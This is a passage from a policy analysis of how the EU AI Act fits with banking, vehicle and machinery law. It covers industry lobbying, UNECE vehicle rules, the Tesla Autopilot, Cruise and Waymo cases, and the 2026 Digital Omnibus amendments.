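In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. It found no significant contradictions. The EBA said the AI Act complements financial rules that already provide a comprehensive framework for managing risk. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but said firms and supervisors might need to do some work to integrate the two sets of requirements.

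Two months later the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons published a report on AI in financial services. It said the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet them.

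The EBA compared texts, whereas the committee looked at preparedness, so their conclusions can both be true even though they look opposed. Someone arguing for or against an exemption could easily quote only one. For example, a law can require every bank to have a plan for a supplier's failure, even if they all plan to switch to the same other supplier. Comparing texts would confirm that the duty exists, but it would take a stress test or an actual failure to show that the plans don't work together.

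The EBA and the British regulators were also looking at different legal systems. The EBA was asking how banking law fits with the EU AI Act, which already contains duties on training data and human oversight. Its finding that the two are complementary suggests, if anything, that the AI Act adds something, and doesn't show that banking law would be sufficient alone. Britain has no such act, so if its regulators' general rules leave something out, no AI law that applies across industries covers it.

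Respondents to DP5/22 had said that the Senior Managers regime could deal with AI. In principle it can, because it makes a named executive responsible for each major part of a firm. But this is not much use until the executive knows what the responsibility involves, and the committee was concerned about whether they would know what to check in a system whose workings the supplier can't fully explain.

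Each body also has its biases. The EBA wrote some of the guidelines in its comparison, so it had a reason to find them adequate. A parliamentary committee gets more attention for a warning than for reassurance, and this one could not point to a major AI failure in British finance. Still, later events support the committee's emphasis on preparedness. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. A month earlier, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, American state attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year.

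The committee also urged the Treasury to designate AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would let financial regulators supervise the services that banks buy from them. The Treasury had held this power for more than a year but had not yet designated any company.

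## How did vehicles stay outside most of the AI Act, and did vehicle safety rules catch AI failures?

Car makers got a larger exemption from the AI Act than banks did. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, put vehicle law on the list that later became Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act does not apply to AI that steers or brakes a car. The car industry mostly asked lawmakers to keep that part of the draft unchanged, while MedTech Europe spent the next three years asking for changes.

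### What car makers and suppliers asked for

CLEPA (2020), which represents makers of car parts, welcomed an AI law in its May 2020 reply to the Commission's white paper and agreed that some uses of AI in transport were high-risk. But it wanted any AI requirements for cars to go into type approval, the certification a vehicle model needs before it can be sold in the EU. It argued that checking the same car under two laws would cost more and could produce conflicting requirements.

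This is mainly an argument about who should enforce AI duties. CLEPA came closer to claiming that existing law was sufficient when it discussed accuracy. It thought the Commission's ideas on accuracy suited products that did not already face strict performance tests. It also wanted the AI law to cover vehicles outside type approval, such as some delivery vehicles, much as COCIR had wanted rules for health software outside device law.

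CLEPA also objected to the content of two proposed duties. It accepted that data quality can be critical to safety but opposed making it mandatory, arguing that engineers can train good systems on imperfect data and that there is no agreed way to measure a dataset's quality. It wanted specific obligations only for the data used in testing. This is reasonable up to a point, because a pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car brakes, however it was trained. But a gap in the training data may well recur in the test data, as in the chest-scan example.

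CLEPA's objection on human oversight was better. Nobody can approve each decision of a self-driving car in real time, so CLEPA proposed that oversight should mean checking the system's decision-making before sale. VDA, the German car industry association, later warned in its July 2023 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that a duty to let humans intervene could interfere with emergency braking, which is useful because it acts when the driver hasn't.

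By December 2020 CLEPA had a longer position paper, *Artificial Intelligence*. It argued that with robust tests before sale, manufacturers have less need to show why an automated car made its decisions, "only that it made the right decisions". It also argued that low levels of driving automation should be exempt from the high-risk duties because they always leave the driver "in primary control". Tesla's Autopilot, discussed below, challenges the second argument.

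ACEA, the European car makers' association, published its own paper that year. It wanted a "proportionate and flexible" framework, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Position Paper*. Lölfing's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* says the Commission followed calls from ACEA and similar associations for a "sectoral and light-touch approach".

The timing is consistent with car industry lobbying, but the Commission might have put cars in Section B even without it. When it proposed the Act, the Commission distinguished between two kinds of product law. Newer laws set general requirements, leave the details to technical standards, and often rely on notified bodies. Older laws set detailed technical rules, and a public authority approves the product. The Commission designed the AI Act to fit the newer kind. Cars, aircraft, ships and trains all came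 under the older kind, and all went into Section B.

The industry then defended the result. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, responded to the 2021 proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, saying it trusted that Parliament and Council would support the Commission's approach. ACEA and thirteen other organisations urged Parliament not to depart too far from the original proposal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

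VDA also backed the exclusion, and made a stronger claim about existing practice than CLEPA had. It wrote that developers already use risk management for vehicle software, and that experience shows "there were no shortcomings during or after a product launch". It offered no evidence for this, and the claim is hard to believe given how often car makers recall vehicles over software faults. American regulators had by then been investigating Autopilot for almost two years.

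Suppose a car's voice assistant starts talking nonsense, the driver argues with it, and the car drifts into oncoming traffic. VDA said the assistant should not count as a safety component, because the accident happened only through the driver's reaction and rules on driver distraction already cover that. This is plausible for a voice assistant, but it would be a bad general principle for driver assistance, where the most common danger may be that the system works well enough that people stop watching the road.

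### What the Act tells the Commission to do

Lawmakers still gave the AI Act some influence over vehicle AI. *Article 107* of the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI systems that are safety components under the EU's main type-approval regulation. *Article 109* does the same for rules under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, which covers features such as emergency braking.

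These clauses are weaker than they may look, because neither sets a deadline and both use the wording that the German Medical Association criticised in the proposal for medical devices. They also refer only to the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, not to the separate obligations of providers and deployers. The Commission could therefore follow both clauses fully without giving a robotaxi company any duties as the operator of its cars.

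Still, the industry expected the two clauses to have some effect. VDA complained in 2023 that transferring the requirements into vehicle law would take a lot of resources, and Lölfing thought that future rules could "hugely impact" the development of automated cars. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted any vehicle rule under either clause. The EU's main regulation on automated driving dates from August 2022, two years before the AI Act, so it wasn't adopted under them. Until the Commission acts, car makers have the Section B exclusion without the AI requirements that CLEPA had offered to accept inside type approval.

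Vehicle regulators may not be ready to write such requirements. Much of the EU's technical vehicle law comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum's records show regulators gradually becoming less comfortable with the industry's view.

In May 2023, the international car makers' organisation OICA told one of the forum's working parties that existing UN regulations were "still effective" for AI as vehicles then used it. According to the record of CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the British expert replied that regulators needed to consider AI's specific challenges, and later raised the need for provisions on training data. Japan's expert was concerned about what happens after deployment. The paper described the principle of validating software and then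 freezing it, which the French expert liked because frozen software stays the same as the version that passed.

The result was a UNECE guidance document, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that developers validate AI before deployment and that updates not significantly change a certified function without new certification. The working party had drafted it as a resolution but changed the label because the text was immature.

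Less than a year later, Britain and Germany asked the forum to set up a group on AI. Their proposal, summarised in UNECE's *AI* (2025), said that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how developers build AI that performs safety-critical functions. This is about as direct an answer to the claim of sufficiency as one could want, and it comes from two governments with large car industries. (The same proposal warned that general AI laws might not suit the sector either.)

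The forum set up the group, but the one-year work plan proved too ambitious. UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026) describes a revised mandate from March 2026 for the group to write a reference document with guiding questions and answers. Sweden's representative supported the new mandate but said the forum would still need to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI.

### How a car gets approved in Europe

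Suppose a car maker develops a system that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways while the driver watches the road. To sell it in the EU, the company applies to a national approval authority. A technical service, often a private testing company, tests the system and reviews the documents. If the design passes, the authority issues an approval that is valid throughout the EU. The authority also checks that the systems the factory builds continue to match the approved design.

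UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, sets the requirements for this kind of driver assistance. The system must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, give escalating warnings if not, and eventually stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers more advanced lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road in certain motorway conditions but require them to take over when prompted. It first allowed this only up to 60 km/h, and later up to 130 km/h.

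Software updates can also change cars after sale, and UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing them. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the approval extended. The AI Act's rules on substantial modification address the same problem, but the vehicle rules were in place first.

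EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated parking. The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in which the system can drive, show that it has a sound process for managing safety, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report problems once the vehicles are in use. The regulation's suggested target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation.

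That target is clear but hard to verify. EU law has capped approvals of such cars at 1,500 of each type a year. If a company ran 1,500 of them for ten hours a day, they would drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. A fleet that exactly met the target would average roughly one death every two years, so a first year without deaths would prove little. The authority therefore has to rely mainly on simulation, test drives and the company's own safety case. According to Ashurst, a law firm, the EU has been amending its rules to allow unlimited numbers, starting with automated parking.

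The UN forum adopted wider rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their car drives at least as well as a competent human, record safety data, and keep monitoring performance after sale. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

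The new rules take two legal forms. One is a UN regulation for countries that use type approval, including EU members. It could not take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News had reported in June that the rules should enter into force in about a month. The other form is a global technical regulation with much the same content, described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It is partly for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States, which can decide through their own procedures whether to adopt it.

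The forum's experts also had to revise the older rules to allow for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, counted 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations by June 2026. These amendments don't refute OICA's 2023 statement, which covered only AI as vehicles then used it, but they show how quickly such a claim can become outdated. The forum already plans further changes to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

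### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify under a 1966 statute that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate any defect that creates an unreasonable risk. When an investigation finds such a defect, the manufacturer usually agrees to a recall, but NHTSA can order one.

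A company can therefore sell a new driving system without prior approval, provided that the rest of the car meets the standards. At the time of the three cases below, no federal standard specified how well an automated system must drive. In June 2021 NHTSA partly made up for this by ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and they had to report serious ones within a day. It relaxed the order in 2025.

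Many existing standards assumed a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals. In a policy roadmap published in December 2020, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main American car makers' association, asked regulators to modernise the standards and create a new class for automated vehicles. It also wanted more exemptions, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The industry thus praised existing rules when they helped it avoid a new law, but asked to change those that kept new cars off the road. Both positions can be sensible, but together they make it harder to treat the industry's praise for existing rules as a neutral technical judgment.

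The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also published principles on driver monitoring in 2021, and its later paper on AI describes systems that detect distraction and fatigue. The Alliance presents these systems as a way to reduce human error, but they matter just as much for errors that automation encourages.

### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, concluded in September 2017 that Autopilot had let the driver go too long without paying attention. It recommended that manufacturers find better ways to detect inattention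 than sensing whether a hand is turning the wheel.

NHTSA opened another investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes or come close to first responders. It expanded the investigation in June 2022. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver.

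NHTSA published its findings in April 2024. It had examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and said Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

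In every one of these crashes, the driver was "in primary control" in the sense CLEPA had used when it asked for low automation to be exempt from the high-risk duties. The figures therefore show that making drivers formally responsible is a poor safeguard. They don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA did not compare these cars with similar cars driven without it.

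NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes that police record. Regulators who rely on manufacturers' reports will miss many of the other crashes.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Drivers had kept crashing after the update. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse, so drivers who did not want to be supervised could avoid that part.

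American defect law covered this failure because it holds manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and an online update reached two million cars far faster than garages could have. But the recall came seven and a half years after the Florida crash. A standard on driver monitoring could have forced Tesla to address the problem before sale, but the UN's standard came only in 2024.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

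On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after one. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again.

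Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA mentioned the collision but left out the dragging. According to the law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, Cruise staff met with officials the day after the collision and tried to play the full video, relying on it to show what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not describe the dragging, although many people at the company knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the first part of the event, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

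In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Regulators responded much faster to Cruise than they had to Autopilot. The reporting order gave NHTSA a specific requirement to enforce, and it is easier to prove that a report left out a material fact than that a driving system is unreasonably dangerous. California could also act at once because it had granted the permits, a power that NHTSA does not have over most cars. Both agencies still depended heavily on the company for information. If Cruise had withheld the end of the video, the public record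 might have described a robotaxi that braked hard after a human driver caused an accident.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi going around such a bus. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six.

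Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025. It filed the formal recall about three weeks later, on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, Waymo's filing reported no collisions.

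The fix evidently didn't end the violations. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

Neither statement settles how well the fix worked. To use invented figures, if Waymo cars illegally passed 12 buses in the 30 million miles before the fix and 18 in the 100 million miles after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.18 per million miles. The real rate could also have stayed the same or risen. Outsiders can't calculate it, because the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA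 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo's figure is also weak evidence, because a violation is counted only if someone notices it and issues a citation, and most school buses don't run in summer.

Even a large fall in the rate would not remove a weakness in the recall system, because NHTSA does not test a software remedy before the company installs it. Here the company identified the fault, wrote the fix and declared it complete, and the regulator did not formally ask whether it had worked until nearly a year later.

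### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

The three cases are all failures, and listing only failures can make a safe technology look dangerous. The best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, although that estimate is less certain because there were so few of these crashes.

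These differences are too large to dismiss. An insurance study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found large differences, with 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of crash reports, which human drivers often don't file after minor accidents.

Waymo employees took part in both studies. The crash comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in four cities with mostly good weather. It also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. At the overall American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.7 deaths, so human drivers would have about an even chance of driving that far without a death.

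Regulators have relied too readily on a company's mileage data before. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017, it cited a fall of almost 40% in crashes that set off airbags after Tesla introduced automatic steering. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, later sued for the data and found that mileage was missing for most of the cars. Among those with complete records, the crash rate had risen. The Tesla case is a reason to want independent access to Waymo's data, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve Waymo's results, since its researchers have published much more about their methods than NHTSA did then.

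The crash studies also measure something different from the school bus violations, which involved no reported collisions. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly make an error that most of them would not. A regulator who looked only at the average would have no reason to investigate the school bus violations, but judging a fleet by those violations alone might lead the regulator to take vehicles off the road that prevent many injuries.

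### What the AI Act's duties would have added

All three cases are from the United States, where vehicles don't need approval before sale, so they reveal less about the European system that the exclusion protects. Europe has had fewer automated cars on its roads and has no comparable public database of their crashes, so its shorter list of known failures is weak evidence that its system works better.

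The AI Act would have addressed driver over-reliance better than American law did. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too much. A manufacturer that had to address this before sale would have found it harder to treat a hand on the wheel as sufficient evidence of attention. But UN Regulation 171 is more useful to an engineer, because it specifies what the car must detect and how it must respond. The Act's duties for deployers, such as hospitals, would not have helped, because the Act does not count a person driving privately as a deployer.

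European vehicle law already covers software changes after sale through UN Regulation 156, so adding the AI Act's test for substantial modifications might have changed little. The United States has neither rule. If NHTSA had been required to approve Waymo's update, its staff might have asked for results from staged encounters with school buses. But their review might also have delayed a partial improvement, leaving children crossing the road at greater risk in the meantime.

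The case for the Act is stronger on training data. Article 10 requires providers to look for gaps in their data, as described earlier, and to consider where people will use the system. Vehicle approval, like device law, mostly judges performance, and a test with one standard child dummy may not reveal that a camera system detects children less reliably than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues' study of eight pedestrian detectors from published research, found such a difference, but it did not test the detectors in commercial cars. The British expert's request for provisions on training data suggests that some vehicle regulators see the same weakness in the approval rules.

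A data duty might have done less to prevent the school bus failures. Reuters reports that the defect could make the cars pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. NHTSA has not determined the cause, but this suggests that the cars often reacted to the bus and then wrongly decided to go. A driving test with a bus that stayed stopped for a minute could have exposed the problem, whichever law required the test.

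Cruise is the clearest case in which another law would have added little. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. NHTSA's order already required a report within one day, and the report Cruise sent omitted the most important fact.

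## Why did machinery win an exemption in 2026 when medical devices did not?

Car makers were outside most of the AI Act from the start and only had to keep it that way. Machinery makers started in Section A of Annex I, alongside makers of medical devices, toys and lifts, so they could get out only if lawmakers amended a law that had already passed. In 2026 lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. This seems odd at first, because the Commission had proposed moving medical devices but not machinery.

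### Two proposals and a vote

The first proposal was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once). The Commission mainly wanted more time because technical standards for high-risk AI were late. It proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the standards, with August 2028 as the latest date for products. The proposal's title lists two laws to amend, the AI Act and the EU's aviation regulation. The final law's title adds the Machinery Regulation of 2023 because negotiators added the machinery exemption.

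Medical devices were covered by a separate bill, which the European Commission (2025) proposed on 16 December 2025 to simplify the MDR and IVDR. According to its full title, the bill would also change the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This change would move medical devices to Section B, a move BVMed later supported.

Parliament then went much further than the Commission had in either bill. On 26 March 2026 it adopted a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus that would have moved every law in Section A to Section B. This change would have freed makers of machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties.

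Olbrechts, who supported this vote, wrote for MedTech Europe that Parliament had chosen "not to delete or weaken" the high-risk requirements for medical devices. Health Action International, which criticized it, said medical AI would keep its high-risk label but would "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations".

Health Action International was right about the immediate effect, since Section B products have no such duties until EU lawmakers write them into sectoral law. Olbrechts was describing what would happen after that. Parliament's text did not require lawmakers to add the duties, according to the testing firm TÜV AI.Lab, which called the relevant provisions purely programmatic, meaning that they only set out an aim.

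TÜV AI.Lab reports that neither the member states, negotiating through the Council, nor the Commission accepted Parliament's view that sectoral laws already contained sufficient requirements for AI.

### What TÜV AI.Lab found in the product laws

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), published in March during this dispute, is a gap analysis of the twelve product laws then in Section A. TÜV AI.Lab checked whether each law mentions AI, self-evolving systems, autonomous systems or anything similar, and how far it deals with risks specific to AI.

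Of the twelve laws, only the Machinery Regulation has AI-specific requirements, and these cover AI only in part. The MDR and IVDR have general rules on software design, risk management and performance, but do not mention AI. Several of the older laws, including those on lifts, cable cars and gas appliances, do not mention software.

TÜV AI.Lab's comparison is good evidence against anyone who told lawmakers that product law already has rules about AI, but much weaker evidence against the claim that general duties are enough. The Lifts Directive does not mention software, yet a lift whose doors close on a passenger is unsafe whether a relay or a neural network closed them. A law can also mention AI repeatedly and require very little. Showing that general duties are not enough requires an example of a failure that they missed or could not have covered, but TÜV AI.Lab compared only texts.

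Its finding matters more for specific duties that nobody could reasonably infer from a general duty. A manufacturer told to make a safe lift will probably test the doors, but it is less likely to conclude that it must examine where its training data came from or keep automatic logs for investigators to read after an accident.

Toys are the best example in the analysis. The EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation in 2025, which will replace the old directive in August 2030. It contains no requirements for AI either, but its recitals state that toys with AI systems must comply with the AI Act. Lawmakers had left AI out of the toy law because they expected the AI Act to cover it. Had Parliament's position become law, each law would have relied on the other to cover AI in toys.

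TÜV AI.Lab overstates its conclusion in places. It says that AI in these sectors would be "gar nicht reguliert" (not regulated at all), although it acknowledges for one law after another that AI products would still have to meet the general safety requirements. It also has an interest in the outcome, because the five TÜV companies that set it up as a joint venture in 2023 sell testing and certification, and the AI Act gives them more to test. This interest is a reason to check its legal readings, which anyone can do against the text of the laws, and it matters more for its forecasts.

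The main forecast was that moving the sectors out of the AI Act would leave a gap of five to ten years without AI rules. TÜV AI.Lab expected lawmakers to finish amending the sectoral laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, with the new rules applying from the early to mid-2030s. But under the delay then being negotiated, the Act's own duties for these products would not have started until August 2028. If the sectoral rules had started between January 2031 and January 2035, people would have lost the Act's protection for about two and a half to six and a half years, which is still a long time for products such as toys and lifts to go without the rules lawmakers had intended.

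### What the negotiators agreed

Parliament, Council and Commission hoped to finish by the end of April. Talks on 28 April failed, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to disagreement over Annex I. The negotiators could not argue for long, because the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. (Product makers had another year, so the deadline put more pressure on the negotiators than on the industries arguing about Annex I.)

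Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline.

| Products | Commission's proposals, late 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Section A | Section B | Section B, with AI requirements to follow |
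| Medical devices and diagnostics | Section B, through the device reform | Section B | Section A |
| Toys, lifts and the rest of Section A | Section A | Section B | Section A |
| Cars, aircraft, trains | Section B | Section B | Section B |

Machinery got a more demanding exemption than cars did. The European Parliament and Council ordered the Commission to use delegated acts to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect providers' duties on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The clauses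 on cars set neither a standard of protection nor a deadline.

This is close to what the claim about enforcement would justify, since the duties move into the law that machinery regulators already apply. But the list leaves out Article 26, which covers deployers, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine would have no duty under the AI Act to assign someone to oversee it or to tell workers beforehand that they will be subject to high-risk AI. EU workplace safety law imposes some similar duties, since it requires employers to assess risks and train staff. The list also omits Article 25, which requires companies that supply AI components to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. A robot maker that buys its vision model from another firm will have to negotiate for that information.

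For medical devices and the other products still in Section A, the high-risk duties start on the same date, 2 August 2028. Their makers may get relief if the Commission uses its power, described earlier, to limit duties where sectoral law protects people equally well. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to release hospitals from their duties.

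Lawmakers also responded to some of the practical complaints. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how firms can fit the AI Act's risk and quality management requirements into their existing systems. It must also ask the standards bodies to write standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws. Testing bodies can apply once to be designated under both sets of rules if the product law provides for a single application, which partly addresses BVMed's worry about a full second procedure.

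One of these concessions may help less than it appears to. Notified bodies already authorised under a Section A law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months without being designated under the AI Act. This period began on 27 July 2026, so it ends in January 2028, six months before the duties start. A firm that seeks an assessment in those last six months will need a notified body designated under the AI Act.

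In *AI omnibus* (2026), the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the result a "major win" for manufacturers and complained that lawmakers had left medical technology behind. It said manufacturers would no longer face "double conformity assessment" and would save money as a result. The first claim is exaggerated, because Article 43(3) already combined the assessments under both laws for Section A products. How much manufacturers save will depend on the delegated acts. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully, a machine maker will do most of the same work under a different law and save mainly on legal advice and paperwork. Much larger savings would be a reason to check whether the protection is still consistent.

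### Is a robot covered once it has stopped learning?

The machinery industry had a better starting point than most because its new law at least mentions machine learning. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) requires makers to consider the risks of "self-evolving" behaviour in machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within defined limits, record safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it. Settings must also be protected against uncontrolled changes while the machine is learning. A few further rules apply to autonomous mobile machines.

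Suppose a firm sells a robot arm that is bolted to the floor and packs boxes. A camera watches the area around it, and a vision model stops the arm when a person comes within reach. The firm trained the model in its own laboratory and froze it before sale, so the model does not change during use.

TÜV AI.Lab reads the regulation as leaving out machines like this one, and notes that such fully trained systems are especially common in practice. The wording mostly supports that reading. The rules about learning phases don't apply to a machine that doesn't learn after sale, and the rules on mobile machines don't apply to a stationary arm. "Self-evolving" is a strained description of a model that no longer changes, though someone could argue that it also covers behaviour the model acquired through training in the laboratory.

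The robot can still fail even though its model is frozen. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model was trained on pictures of workers in orange vests and detects 99.9% of workers dressed that way, but only 98% of one customer's staff, who wear dark blue overalls. If people come within reach of the arm 200 times a day, the robot would miss about one person every five days at the first rate and four a day at the second.

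General machinery law could deal with this fairly well. The maker must assess the risks of foreseeable use, which includes use by customers whose staff do not wear orange. Even the 99.9% rate would be unacceptable if the camera were the only safeguard. A competent engineer would add a light curtain, which stops the arm when anything of any colour breaks a beam. In this case, a general duty that does not mention AI might protect workers better than a duty to document the training data. TÜV AI.Lab's method would miss this because it counts the regulation as not covering frozen models.

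The harder problem is who checks that the maker did any of this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety, and describes the Machinery Regulation as now the main framework for AI with a safety function. But whether the new AI requirements will apply to the packing robot depends on a chain of definitions:

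1. The vision model is a safety component, since its purpose is to protect people from the arm. (A model that only checked whether the boxes were properly sealed would not be, unless its failure could endanger someone.)
2. Article 6(1) of the AI Act counts a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.
3. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety systems with self-evolving behaviour. If a frozen model is not self-evolving, the robot does not fall into that category, and the maker can probably assess it without a notified body.
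4. The Commission's new requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so they would not apply to this robot.

The answer may change if the firm uses a camera unit sold separately as a protective device. Under the Machinery Regulation, makers of devices that detect the presence of people can skip the notified body only if they follow harmonised standards. It is unclear whether that counts as needing a third-party assessment. Lawmakers explained in a recital that makers of Section A products can still rely on standards when the product contains high-risk AI. This suggests that lawmakers regard such products as high-risk even if their makers can skip the notified body. But machinery is no longer in Section A, so the recital does not strictly apply to it.

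If the robot does fall outside, the exemption is not the cause. The same definitions would have kept it outside the high-risk duties while machinery was still in Section A, because the AI Act relies on machinery law to identify risky products. Opponents of the exemption could fairly say that the Machinery Regulation misses frozen models, but on this reading the AI Act missed them too. The Commission could narrow the gap by treating trained models as self-evolving in its guidance, or lawmakers could add a category to the Machinery Regulation.

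### Why the two industries got different results

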